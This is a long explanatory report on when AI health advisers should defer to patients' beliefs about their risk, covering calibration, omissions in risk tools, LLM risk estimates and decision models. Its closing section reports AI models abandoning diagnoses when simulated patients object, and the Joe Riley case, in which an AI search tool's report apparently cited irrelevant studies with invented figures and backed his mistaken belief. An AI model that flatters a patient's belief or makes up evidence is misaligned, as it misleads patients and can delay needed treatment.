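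Race can still influence a system when it is left out of the data. *Bias in vital signs?* reports that machine learning models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, and a chatbot might infer education from a few messages. The developer would therefore need to check how often its system defers to each group. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* suggests that race may be more suitable for this kind of audit than for making predictions.

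### Small groups and learned answers

Dividing patients into smaller groups leaves the adviser with less data on each group. If seven out of ten patients in a group choose correctly, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from 0.35 to 0.93, so the adviser cannot tell whether q is above the break-even point of 0.57. If 70 out of 100 choose correctly, the interval is 0.60 to 0.79, which is enough to justify following the patients' judgement. Trying many policies on the same data also makes the best-scoring one look better than it is. Ida and colleagues limited the complexity of their assignment rules and corrected their estimates for this bias.

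Merging similar groups helps, as in the hospital study, but some groups will still be too uncertain to judge. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers a related problem, in which hidden factors have influenced who received a treatment. It suggests that when the data are too weak to support a compulsory assignment, letting people choose may make use of what they privately know. The same reasoning favours deferring to patients in groups too small to assess.

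Patients might also learn to mention long-lived aunts if doing so stops a chatbot from arguing with them. In the electricity study, households could similarly have raised their rebate by using extra power in July, the month that set their baseline, so the researchers kept the formula secret until August. Secrecy is harder to defend in medicine, where patients need to know the reasons for advice to weigh it.

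Patients have little to gain from misleading a chatbot, since they can ignore its advice. They would have much more to gain from misleading an insurer that used the same system to decide which treatments to pay for, so the insurer would have to check their answers against medical records. In the clinic example, if every new patient learned to pass as a returning one, the adviser would follow everybody, and the average gain would fall from 0.23 to 0.18, the same as without sorting.

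## How far patients' risk beliefs err and whether information corrects them

An adviser deciding whether to follow patients' beliefs needs to know how often those beliefs lead to the wrong treatment. Surveys usually measure only how well the beliefs match a calculated risk, and the results vary widely even for a single disease.

### Opposite results on heart disease

*Discordance Between Perceived Risk and Cardiovascular Health in Women of Reproductive Age* (Stanislas, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) found that 56.8% of a group of US women underestimated their risk of heart disease and only 2.2% overestimated it. *Cardiovascular disease risk perception among community adults in South China* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) found that 63.3% of participants overestimated theirs. Most of the Egyptian women in *Accuracy of self-perceived cardiovascular disease risk and factors predicting risk underestimation*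 (Tawfik, Soliman and Abdel-Fatah, 2024) judged their risk correctly.

| | Sample | Measure of belief | Yardstick | Under | Accurate | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanislas and colleagues | 139 women aged 18–50, Baltimore and Washington | Risk compared with others of the same age and sex | Heart health score | 56.8% | 41.0% | 2.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | 692 adults, Hangzhou | Agreement with eight statements | Ten-year risk, in three bands | 6.6% | 30.1% | 63.3% |
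| Tawfik and colleagues | 390 women aged 45 or over, Ismailia | Ten-year risk: low, moderate or high | Ten-year risk, in three bands | 24.1% | 68.2% | 7.7% |

The US result depends heavily on how the study defined an underestimate. It used a score from 0 to 100 that combines habits such as diet and sleep with measurements such as blood pressure. A woman counted as underestimating her risk if she scored below 80 and called her risk average or lower. But 71% of the women scored below 80, so a typical woman who correctly answered "average" counted as underestimating her risk. If every woman had known her exact rank in the sample, and the healthiest third had answered "below average", the middle third "average" and the least healthy third "above average", about 37% would still have counted as underestimating their risk and none as overestimating it.

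However, the women did not know their rank. Stanislas and colleagues also compared each woman's answer with her position among women of similar age, which is a fairer test. Agreement was 54%, slightly below the 59% expected by chance. The headline figure therefore exaggerates the bias, but the women's answers were still a poor guide to their heart health.

In Hangzhou the method pushed the result the other way, towards overestimation. Participants weren't asked for a probability. Instead, a statistical procedure sorted them into three classes by their answers to the eight statements, and the researchers matched these classes to calculated risks of under 5%, 5–9.9%, and 10% or more. People in the "moderate" class leaned towards disagreeing with the statements, with an average answer of about 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Yet 211 of them were counted as overestimating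 their risk because their calculated risk was below 5%. People in this lowest band could not be counted as underestimating. They were 63% of the sample and 341 of the 438 people counted as overestimating.

Tawfik and colleagues matched believed risk to calculated risk most closely, because they asked women about the same ten-year risk that the World Health Organization chart estimates. But their question did not define terms such as "low" and "moderate". A woman who believed her risk was 12% and considered that low would be counted as mistaken, because anything from 10% to just under 20% is moderate on the chart. Accuracy was 68% overall but differed widely by risk group. Of the women at low risk, 91% said so, but 14 of the 15 at high risk underestimated it.

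### Which side of the threshold

These percentages don't measure the share of people who would choose correctly, because a mistaken belief does harm only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of her treatment threshold. The Ismailia results allow a rough estimate of that share if we assume that the chart is right, that the women meant the same things by "low", "moderate" and "high" as the chart does, and that they would all have the same threshold for some preventive treatment.

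| Threshold | Women above it who believed they were above it | Women below it who believed they were below it | All women on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88 of 173 (51%) | 197 of 217 (91%) | 285 of 390 (73%) |
| 20% | 1 of 15 (7%) | 365 of 375 (97%) | 366 of 390 (94%) |

With a treatment threshold of 20%, nearly all the women place themselves on the correct side, but their beliefs are almost useless for deciding whether to take the treatment. Eleven would take it and only one of them would need it, so treating nobody would be right slightly more often than following the women's beliefs. With a threshold of 10%, more of the women are mistaken, but 88 of the 108 who would take the treatment would need it.

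Patients differ in the level of risk at which they want treatment. In *Patient Preference Distribution for Use of Statin Therapy*, Brodney, Valentine and colleagues (2021) gave 304 adults personalised information about the benefits and harms of statins, which lower cholesterol. In the groups with a ten-year risk below 20%, no more than 51% wanted the drug. Three-quarters of a group wanted it only once the group's minimum risk reached 20%. Even with personalised information, people disagreed about whether a statin was worth taking, so a survey that records only beliefs and calculated risks cannot identify who would choose wrongly.

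### From beliefs to treatments

Some researchers have compared patients' beliefs with the treatments they later had. A woman with cancer in one breast can ask surgeons to also remove the healthy one to prevent a second cancer. Guidelines reserve this operation for women at increased risk, such as those with a BRCA gene mutation. According to *Second primary breast cancer after unilateral mastectomy*, the operation does not improve survival in patients without a clear predisposition to breast cancer.

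Sbaity, Diab and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Patient Decision-Making in Breast Cancer Surgery*, telephoned 176 women who had had a breast removed at a Beirut hospital, including 26 who had also had the healthy breast removed. They asked how many of 100 women would develop cancer in the other breast within five years if it was not removed. The actual figure is about 2, but the women who had both breasts removed estimated 35 on average, and the others estimated 18.

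This fits the idea that an exaggerated fear of cancer leads to unnecessary surgery, but the women who kept their healthy breast also overestimated the risk, by a factor of more than nine, and still made the choice that guidelines favour for most patients. Their doctors may have influenced them more than their beliefs about risk did. Following the doctor's recommendation was important to 95% of them, compared with 54% of the women who had the healthy breast removed. Besides reducing their risk, most of the women who had it removed wanted peace of mind, and 65% wanted their breasts to match.

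The Beirut interviews took place five years after surgery on average, by which time a woman may have adjusted her beliefs to fit her decision. The treatment itself can also change what patients believe. Kim, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Disparities in contralateral prophylactic mastectomy use among women with early-stage breast cancer*, surveyed 2,182 US women two to four years after diagnosis. White women who had had the healthy breast removed put their chance of a second breast cancer about 15 percentage points lower than white women who had not. Among black women the difference was about 5 points, which could be due to chance. The operation reduces the risk, so a lower estimate afterwards is reasonable, but it doesn't show what a woman believed when she chose. The Beirut team avoided this second problem by asking about women who had not had the operation.

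Stated probabilities can also be hard to interpret. In the American survey, just over half of the women who answered put their chance at exactly 0% or 50%, and some of those who said 50% may have meant that they had no idea. A chatbot that took a 50% answer literally would conclude that the patient believed her risk was far above a threshold like Ruth's.

Deciding whether to take drugs that prevent breast cancer is closer to Ruth's decision. Five of the seven interview-based studies in the review *Factors affecting uptake and adherence to breast cancer chemoprevention* reported that women who felt at higher risk were more likely to take the drugs. But beliefs about risk do not seem to be the main obstacle. *Barriers to preventive therapy for breast and other major cancers* attributes the low use of tamoxifen, one of these drugs, mainly to worries about side effects and the lack of any proven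 reduction in deaths. It cites uptake of only 10% among premenopausal women at high-risk clinics, for whom the balance of benefits and risks is largely favourable. Many of those who refuse may therefore resemble the version of Ruth who accepts her 20% risk but minds the side effects more than most.

Very few women who are told their risk of breast cancer go on to take drugs to prevent it. *How do we increase uptake of tamoxifen and other anti-estrogens* reports that after high-risk women used a web-based decision aid, which set out their options and the likely results, 0.5% took raloxifene and none took tamoxifen. In another project, doctors screened more than 5,700 women and found 868 at high risk, of whom 2% started a preventive drug. The other 98% can't be counted as informed refusals, because only 6.4% of the high-risk women completed a specialist consultation about their risk.

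Patients can also misjudge what a treatment will do, which affects their choice as much as misjudging the illness. In *Expectations concerning cancer treatment*, a study of advanced lung cancer, 78% of patients put the chance of a cure above 50%, compared with 21% of oncologists. The share of patients who expect a cure varies greatly between studies. In *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy*, 21% of patients starting chemotherapy that was not meant to cure them believed it would. In *Expectations and perception of cancer treatment goals in previously untreated patients*, 26 of 30 such patients held that belief moderately or strongly. The samples are small and include only people receiving treatment or about to start it, so they can't show whether people with lower hopes would have refused.

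*Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer*, a review, cites one study in which patients' ideas before a consultation affected whether they had chemotherapy. Yet correcting an inflated belief may leave the decision unchanged. *Patients' preferences for adjuvant chemotherapy in early-stage breast cancer* reports that almost 40% of patients having chemotherapy said they would accept it even if it had no clinical benefit, compared with 8% of patients who were not eligible for it. The first group had already committed to the treatment, which may have influenced their answers.

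### Whether information corrects beliefs

Information seems to bring patients' beliefs closer to calculated risks, although much of the evidence lacks a proper control group. In *A randomized study of 2 risk assessment models* (López-Fernández, Duran-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), 663 healthy Spanish women with a family history of breast cancer rated their own risk as average, moderate or high before and after receiving a personal assessment. The share whose rating matched the assessment rose from 47% to 65%.

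The researchers randomly assigned women at average or moderate risk to hear their results in person or from a recorded video, and the improvement was similar in both groups. Every group received the information, so the randomised comparison does not show whether the information caused the improvement. Only 47% of participants completed the second questionnaire, and if the rest had stayed at the original level of agreement, overall agreement would be about 55%. New data on genes and breast density also put a third of the women in a different risk group, so some may have ended up agreeing with the assessment without changing their minds. The researchers did not measure whether anyone chose a different treatment.

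The similar results for the video are relevant to AI advisers because they suggest that a clinician does not have to deliver the number in person. The video lasted about four minutes, and only 1% of the women who received it asked for an appointment to clarify their results. But they were less satisfied than the women who saw a clinician, and fewer rated the information as clear (80% compared with 95%). The women who received the video had also all met the clinic's staff at an earlier visit, unlike someone who asks a chatbot about her risk for the first time.

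Trust may explain why some women accept a new estimate and others don't. *Are women's breast cancer risk appraisals in line with updated clinical risk* (Woof, Howell and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 190 women at a family-history clinic in north-west England after a consultant had told them their updated risk. Women with higher estimates generally rated their risk higher (correlation 0.57). They were surveyed an average of eight and a half months after hearing the estimate, so the information had lasted, but the study had no measure of their earlier beliefs and no control group. Women told that their risk had gone up noticed the change, but those told it had gone down did not differ clearly from those told it was the same.

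Most of the earlier studies that Woof and colleagues cite found that women's beliefs about their risk continued to differ from the estimates they received. In one study of women from the general population, some rejected an increased risk because they did not think the risk factors behind it applied to them, much as Ruth points to her aunts. The women in the family-history clinic had been seeing its staff for years. The consultant used an analogy to explain the genetic score and sent each woman a picture illustrating her breast density.

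*Impact of Online Interactive Decision Tools on Women's Decision-Making Regarding Breast Cancer* (Villain, Downham and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 online tools for women deciding whether to have mammograms. Many of the studies of these tools were randomised trials with a control group, so they provide better evidence on whether information causes a change.

| Outcome | Effect of the tools | Certainty of the evidence |
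|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of risk beliefs | Improved (two trials) | Low |
| Worry | Increased (two trials) | Moderate |
| Intention to have screening | No change | High |
| Intention not to have screening | 88% more common (two trials) | Moderate |
| Informed choice about screening | 60% more common | Moderate |
| Attendance within six months | No clear change | Moderate |
| Attendance after 12–16 months | 14% more common | Moderate |

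Risk beliefs improved with only one of the message styles tested. The later rise in attendance is hard to attribute to better beliefs, because only two of the five tools that produced it were tailored to a woman's risk. The others addressed things such as practical barriers to attending.

Attendance is also a doubtful measure of success. Some tools made women more likely to decide against screening and more likely to make an informed choice, meaning one based on adequate knowledge and consistent with their own attitudes. A health service that wanted more mammograms would count the extra refusals as a failure, but for patients, refusal may sometimes be the right result of good information.

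The review contains little evidence on AI advisers. Two of the 22 tools used an AI-based virtual doctor, but neither was one of the seven tailored to a woman's own risk. One led an additional 17% of women to discuss mammography with a health professional, compared with a control video. In the trial of the other, the virtual doctor's communication style affected women's attitudes to screening. An AI system can evidently influence patients, but these trials did not test whether it could correct their beliefs about their own risk, or whether better beliefs would change their choices. Villain and colleagues ended their search in April 2023, so the review does not cover the chatbots people use today.

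Even when people accept that they are at high risk, they may be unable to act on it. *Implementation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction scores in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Gouws, Araya and colleagues, 2026) describes a South African project in which only 37% of the people whom health workers identified as high-risk attended a clinic. Across several such projects, people who stayed away mentioned cost, lack of time, distrust of the health workers and "feeling fine". An adviser could respond to "feeling fine" with better information about risk, but that information would not address the cost.

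### Informative facts and usable facts

An adviser must also decide which facts to give, and the patient may misread the most informative one. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem mathematically in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*. In their example, an algorithm chooses which test results a doctor will see, and the doctor then makes the prediction herself.

In their model, each test has a true weight a, which is how much its result should affect the prediction, and a weight h that the doctor gives it. If the tests are independent and measured on a common scale, leaving a test out adds a² to her average squared error, because she lacks the information. Showing it to her adds (a − h)², because she gives it the wrong weight. The algorithm should therefore show her a test only if (a − h)² is smaller than a². For a test with a positive weight, this means that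 h must be above zero and below 2a, so a doctor who gives a test more than twice its proper weight would do better without it.

| Test | True weight (a) | Doctor's weight (h) | Error if left out | Error if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overreacts to it so strongly that her total error is lowest when the algorithm shows her only the other two. Her error is then 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 if she sees all three and 0.14 if she sees none.

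The answer changes if she can learn. Suppose using a test once teaches her its true weight. If she sees all three tests every time, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that. If she never sees test 1, her error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each one after that. From the third patient on, her total error is lower if she has seen all three tests. Noti and colleagues prove more generally that the algorithm should choose more informative facts the faster the person learns and the more future decisions count.

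Ruth can't learn this way from a single decision, so the model, taken literally, implies that a chatbot should give her whatever she already understands. But it can also explain facts, and a good explanation might correct the weight she gives a fact before she decides. The model also assumes that the algorithm has information about how the person will interpret each fact, whereas a chatbot would have to ask her.

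Noti and colleagues acknowledge that selecting facts in this way could be manipulation. They think the practice is reasonable when little is at stake, but undesirable when it leads a doctor to order costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives. The objection is stronger when facts are withheld from the patient, as they were from Mrs Montgomery.

A milder option is to present the risk more simply. Gouws and colleagues report that many people in the African studies could not interpret percentages without a lot of help and preferred colour-coded categories. In one low-income area of South Africa, people thought of risk as something a person either has or doesn't have. Colours are easier to understand than numbers, but whoever sets the boundary between amber and red is choosing a threshold for the patient.

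Suppose a chatbot told Ruth that she was in the red category, and she took this to mean a 60% risk. If her risk is really 20%, her error would grow from 15 percentage points to 40, and the message would count as harmful under the model. Yet she would now take the drug, which is the better choice for her. If she minded the side effects enough to have a threshold of 25%, the same misreading would lead her to take the drug when she would be better off without it. An adviser that doesn't know a patient's threshold can't tell which misreadings are harmless. It therefore has good reason to give the patient the number as well as the colour, and to check that she has understood it.

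## Whether the calculated risk is closer to the truth than the patient's belief

We can't tell whether Ruth's 5% or her tool's 20% is closer to the truth without knowing her true risk, and it isn't obvious what "true risk" means. An objective probability is a frequency among people who share certain characteristics, and Ruth belongs to many such groups. She is a 58-year-old woman, a 58-year-old woman with particular test results, and a 58-year-old woman with those results and long-lived aunts. The disease may be more common in one of these groups than in another. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

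### How two accurate tools can disagree

A risk tool is calibrated if its estimates match what happens: 9% of the people it places at 9% fall ill, and so on for every other figure. In the earlier example of 100 patients, 80 had a 5% risk and 20 had a 25% risk. Suppose that the 20 are those with a family history of the disease, and that a blood test would divide them into ten with a 42% risk and ten with an 8% risk. Three tools give different results for a patient with the family history and a reassuring blood test:

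| What the tool uses | Patients it groups with her | Her calculated risk | Better treatment at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic characteristics | 100 | 9% | Surveillance (A) |
| The same, plus family history | 20 | 25% | Drug (B) |
| The same, plus the blood test | 10 | 8% | Surveillance (A) |

All three tools are calibrated, but the better treatment changes twice. A calibrated tool may also use very little information about a patient. Humpherys and Jones (2026) point out in *Accuracy Is Not Risk* that a tool would be perfectly calibrated if it gave everyone the population average.

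Still, each extra piece of information improves decisions on average. Compared with surveillance for everyone, acting on the second tool gains 0.6 points per patient and acting on the third gains 0.64. An adviser should therefore aim to estimate the risk among people who match Ruth in everything she knows and everything the tool uses. The tool's 20% leaves out what only Ruth knows, and her 5% may leave out most of what the tool uses.

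### What the breast cancer tool leaves out

The breast cancer tool behind the 1.7% guideline threshold is a good one, but it omits a lot. Manski and Sheshinski list its eight inputs and most of the omissions below. Susan G. Komen's *Tools That Estimate Breast Cancer Risk* lists another omission, breast density.

| | What the tool uses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Whether no, one or several first-degree relatives have had breast cancer | How many such relatives she has, their ages, their ages at diagnosis, and any cancer in second-degree relatives such as aunts |
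| Ancestry | Broad racial or ethnic group | Subgroups such as Ashkenazi Jews, who more often carry harmful BRCA mutations |
| Medical history | Number of biopsies, earlier breast cancer or chest radiotherapy, known BRCA mutation or related syndrome | Breast density |
| Age and reproduction | Current age, age at first period, age at first birth | |
| Habits | | Heavy drinking |

Two of the questions mainly identify women who need a different tool. The National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool* page warns that the estimate is inaccurate for women who have had breast cancer or carry a BRCA mutation. It adds that the tool may underestimate the risk of Black women with previous biopsies and of Hispanic women born outside the United States.

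An omitted fact can put a woman on the other side of the threshold even when the tool is right on average. In these invented figures, each reading is the correct average for the women who receive it:

| Calculated five-year risk | What the woman knows | Share of women with this reading | Her risk given that fact | Side of the 1.7% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Two aunts had breast cancer | 20% | 2.2% | Above |
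| 1.4% | No aunt had it | 80% | 1.2% | Below |
| 1.9% | Her sister had it at 38 | 25% | 3.4% | Above |
| 1.9% | Her sister had it at 80 | 75% | 1.4% | Below |

The guideline would recommend routine surveillance for the woman with two affected aunts, although her risk is high enough to justify more. It would recommend a more aggressive option for the woman whose sister fell ill at 80, and she would be right to doubt that recommendation.

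MDedge, a news site for clinicians, describes a patient whose lifetime risk on this tool was 13.3%, barely above the average of 12.5%. Her clinician also used a second tool, which accounts for her Ashkenazi ancestry and her second-degree relatives' breast or ovarian cancer. Another MDedge article says that two US cancer organisations advise against using the first tool to decide who needs MRI screening, because that tool leaves out this kind of family detail.

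Tools can also disagree because they calculate different things. In *How Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tools Work*, two National Cancer Institute scientists explain to Reynolds that their tool allows for the chance that a woman will die of something else first. Some other tools leave out that chance, which gives a higher figure.

These differences affect many women. DOTmed reports on a University of California, Los Angeles study that ran three common tools on more than 31,000 women. With a five-year risk threshold of 1.67%, more than 21% of the women were high risk by one tool and average risk by another. With a 3% threshold, the figure was just over 5%.

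A patient may not know the facts that a risk tool leaves out, so the tool's omissions don't make her belief right. When López-Fernández and colleagues added breast density and a genetic score to their estimates, about 20% of women moved to a group that needs less surveillance, and 5% moved into the high-risk group. Few women could have guessed their genetic score from what they knew about themselves.

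### How far apart equally good models can be

English doctors use a tool called QRISK to estimate a patient's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years, and they consider statins at 10% or more. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, rebuilt it from the records of 3.9 million patients and then added information step by step. They followed what happened to women whose risk was 9–10% with the inputs of QRISK2, the version then in use:

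| Information added at each step | Range covering 95% of these women |
|---|---|
| The extra inputs of QRISK3, such as migraine and steroid use | 8.0–13.5% |
| Alcohol abuse, anxiety, number of recent prescriptions and similar factors | 7.7–16.1% |
| The calendar year | 4.9–15.0% |
| Region of England | 4.6–15.5% |
| A better method of filling in missing measurements | 4.4–16.3% |

The usual confidence interval for these women was only 9.1–9.9% on average, and it covers chance variation in the data but not the choice of what to put in the model. The standard test of performance, which measures how often the patient with the higher estimate in a pair falls ill first, also hardly distinguished the models. The result for women was 0.86 for the first model and 0.87 for the last.

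Much of the variation came from the calendar year, because cardiovascular disease had been falling by about 4% a year and QRISK did not allow for this. Pate and colleagues estimated that the final model would move 3.8 million people in England below the statin threshold. The tool's developers can correct this flaw, which has nothing to do with what any patient knows about herself. But some of the variation is harder to remove. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* found that individual QRISK3 estimates also changed substantially once researchers allowed for differences between medical practices.

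Among women with a QRISK2-type estimate of 19–20%, the final model's estimates ranged from 9.7% to 34.4%. If Ruth's tool were as unstable as this, nearly all the alternative estimates would still be above her 10% threshold, and her own estimate of 5% would be well outside the range. She should therefore not conclude that her number is as good as any other. The instability matters much more to a woman whose calculated risk is 11%.

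The QRISK models differed mostly in the patient information they used, so two of them could disagree and both be calibrated. Models can also disagree when they use the same information, and then at most one can be right. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model to the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using the same six characteristics. Three of the models were equally good at telling patients with clots from those without. For one patient, these three gave probabilities of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, which fall on both sides of the 2% threshold for further investigation. The two weaker models gave the same patient 0% and 10%.

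Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that developers should report how uncertain these estimates are. The patients they consulted generally wanted to know. But uncertainty about a risk need not change the decision. The drug's advantage for Ruth is 20p − 2, which rises in a straight line with her risk, p, so if she is risk-neutral, only the average of the plausible risks matters. If her risk is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, the drug either loses her 1 point or gains her 5. The average gain is 2 points, the same as if her risk were known to be 20%.

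Uncertainty does make further tests more valuable. A free test that showed which of the two risks was hers would be worth another half point, because she could avoid the drug if her risk was 5%. Uncertainty can also change the average. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 5%. The model's formula put his risk at 5.1%, but the average over all plausible versions of the model was 4.7%. Both figures are so close to the threshold that he would lose very little by choosing wrongly.

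### Risk estimates from language models

A chatbot may give Ruth a number without using any risk tool. Several studies from 2026 suggest she should be wary of such numbers, even from models with extensive medical knowledge.

*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that runs on a laptop. Its confidence in its answers to medical exam questions was well calibrated. It was also good at ranking hospital patients by their risk of dying there, slightly better than a conventional model trained on hospital records. But it predicted an average risk of 31.2%, and only 2.6% of the patients died. The system in *DIASENTINEL* (2026), also built on a language model, initially put people's average risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year at 21.3%, when the true figure was about 6%.

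Developers can correct this kind of error if they know what happened to some of the patients. Lee and colleagues needed only 50 to 200 cases to make the predicted death rates nearly match the actual ones. A hospital has those records, but a chatbot's developer may never learn what happened to the people who asked it about their risk.

Larger models have problems too. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, asked GPT-5.6-Sol to predict how long cancer patients would live. For lung cancer patients in one group, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for a model trained on such patients. But it was worse at ranking patients by risk for every type of cancer, failed most calibration tests and tended to be too pessimistic about long-term survival.

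Calculated risks can be too low as well as too high, so a patient can't simply assume that the true risk is lower. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, gave 11 models 30 invented case notes and asked for each patient's risk of cardiovascular disease. Ten of the models chose too low a risk category more often than too high a one. The models read the notes almost perfectly but made mistakes mainly in the calculation. When the researchers put the facts the models had extracted into the standard formula, agreement with a panel of cardiologists rose sharply. This suggests that a chatbot should collect the facts and run an established tool instead of producing its own estimate. The result would still leave out whatever the tool leaves out, but somebody would at least have checked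 the tool against patients' outcomes.

A model's confidence in its answer is separate from the patient's risk. A chatbot could put Ruth's risk at 20% with 95% confidence, or with very little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was very good at putting likelihoods into words, scoring 0.96, but no model scored above 0.40 at conveying how uncertain an estimate was.

### Why the most likely answer is not a risk

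Even a system with accurate probabilities can mislead people if it reports only the most likely answer. Humpherys and Jones give the invented example of a patient with chest discomfort. The most likely cause is acid reflux, at 52%, and there is an 18% chance of muscle pain. These are almost harmless, with a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. But there is also an 18% chance of a heart attack or a related condition, an 8% chance of a blood clot in the lung and a 4% chance of a tear in the aorta, with risks of 15%, 10% and 50%. The patient's overall risk is the weighted average:

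0.52 × 0.1% + 0.18 × 0.1% + 0.18 × 15% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.04 × 50% ≈ 5.6%

If the system reports only "reflux", a doctor or insurer won't see the 30% chance of something serious. They may assume that the risk is 0.1%, as it is for patients who have reflux, when this patient only probably has it.

The weighted average is reliable only if the system's probabilities are right and each diagnosis is as dangerous for this patient as for others who have it. The probabilities can be wrong when a system is used on a new population. In another example from Humpherys and Jones, developers build a system for reading mammograms at a site where 10% of the images fall into the more suspicious of two categories. A clinic where the figure is 40% then uses the system unchanged. For one image, the correct risk of cancer at the clinic is 4.6%, but the system's output implies 2.5%. A chatbot that learned mainly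 from hospital cases could instead overestimate the risk for people asking questions at home, who are probably healthier.

Ruth's chatbot would make a similar error if it told her only that she will probably stay healthy, because that could be true whether her risk is above or below her threshold.

### What patients know that models lack

Patients' expectations contain information about their risk. The US Health and Retirement Study asked people in late middle age how likely they were to live to 75. *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival* (Hurd and McGarry, 2002) found that those who survived to a later interview had given chances about 50% higher, on average, than those who died. People also revised their answers when they developed a new illness. But medical records might have contained much of the same information, so this comparison alone does not show that people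 knew something a good model would have missed.

In a stricter test, *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (2006), Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry compared older Americans' estimates of their chance of moving into a nursing home within five years with what happened. The estimates helped predict who moved in, even after the economists controlled for the information insurers use to classify applicants. But when people's estimates were ten percentage points higher, their actual rate of entry was higher by much less than that. The estimates were useful evidence, but taking them at face value would have led to large errors.

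The same study shows that people's choices do not always reveal what they know about their own risk. People who expected to need a nursing home were more likely to buy insurance against the cost. Cautious people were also more likely to buy it, but they were less likely to need a nursing home. These effects offset each other, so insured people did not enter nursing homes more often than uninsured people. Anyone who compared only these two groups would have concluded that people knew nothing about their risk.

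Huntington's disease is a contrary case. It is a fatal inherited brain disease, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can settle the question, but few people at risk take it before they have symptoms. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), found that untested people were too optimistic about their chances. They also made decisions about matters such as retirement much as if they did not carry the disease, whereas people who knew they had it behaved quite differently. The researchers propose that people value hope in itself, so they may hold an optimistic belief, and avoid the test that could destroy it, even though they plan worse as a result.

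Ruth's disease is less frightening than Huntington's, but she too may prefer to think she is safe. If so, her 5% estimate reflects her hopes more than her health. None of these three studies compared beliefs with a modern risk tool for a disease like hers, so they can't show how much weight to give her estimate.

### Using a belief as evidence

The adviser could follow Ruth's belief and replace the tool's 20% with her 5%, or it could treat her belief as evidence and combine it with the tool's estimate. Humpherys and Jones observe that clinicians already make a similar distinction. Clinicians combine a test result with what they thought beforehand, but they may let a consultant's considered opinion replace their own. Ruth's belief is more like a test result, and its value depends on how well it separates women at high risk from women at low risk.

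Suppose again that three-quarters of the women with a 20% reading have a 25% risk and a quarter have a 5% risk. Suppose also that 80% of the low-risk women say their risk is about 5%. The revised estimate for a woman who says this depends on how many high-risk women say the same:

| High-risk women who say "about 5%" | Share of those saying it who are low-risk | Revised risk | Better treatment for Ruth |
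|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 20% | Drug (B) |
| 30% | 47% | 16% | Drug (B) |
| 5% | 84% | 8% | Surveillance (A) |

In the first row, everyone is equally optimistic, so Ruth's belief is no evidence about her own risk. In the second, her belief changes the estimate but not the recommendation. It justifies refusing the drug only in the third. For the revised risk to fall below 10%, low-risk women must be more than nine times as likely as high-risk women to say that their risk is about 5%. An adviser who followed Ruth's belief would be assuming that this demanding condition holds, while one who ignored it would be assuming that the first row is correct, which the nursing home study gives some reason to doubt.

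Researchers have seldom collected the data needed to fill in such a table, but a chatbot can learn more by asking Ruth why she believes her risk is 5%. If she mentions something the tool has already counted, such as her sisters' good health, the estimate should not change, because adjusting for it again would count it twice. If she mentions something the tool omits, such as her aunts' long lives, the chatbot can look for and use another tool that includes it. If she says only that she feels well, the chatbot has little reason to move far from 20%, since women who will develop the disease years from now may feel well too.

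## What current AI systems do when a patient holds a mistaken belief

An adviser that treated Ruth's belief as evidence would change its estimate only as far as her reasons justified. But in tests, many AI models drop a medical diagnosis when a simulated patient merely objects to it. The consequences can be serious. One cancer patient put off treatment after an AI system supported his mistaken belief about his illness.

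### The case of Joe Riley

Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells that often grows slowly. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani, told him in August 2024 that it was time to start treatment. Riley wanted to think about it. By their next meeting, he was convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which the leukaemia turns into a more aggressive cancer, and that the treatment would make it worse. Marzbani saw no sign of the transformation in Riley's symptoms, blood tests or scans.

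Riley had been asking several AI tools about his cancer, and he sent Marzbani a report from one of them, the search engine Perplexity. His son Ben, who writes a newsletter about AI, emailed two experts whose research the report cited. One of them, David Bond, thought the cited studies had little to do with the question and some of the percentages were made up. He could not recognise his own research in the summary. Both experts urged Riley to listen to his oncologist. Riley started treatment only when his health was failing, and he needed a break after a few infusions. He died in December 2025, with leukaemia among the official causes.

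Ben Riley does not think AI killed his father. In *The role of AI in the death of my father* (2026), an essay that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he writes that his father feared hospitals and would quite possibly have found other research to justify refusing treatment. The Perplexity report may therefore have changed little, but if his father would otherwise have accepted treatment, it kept him from getting it while he was stronger.

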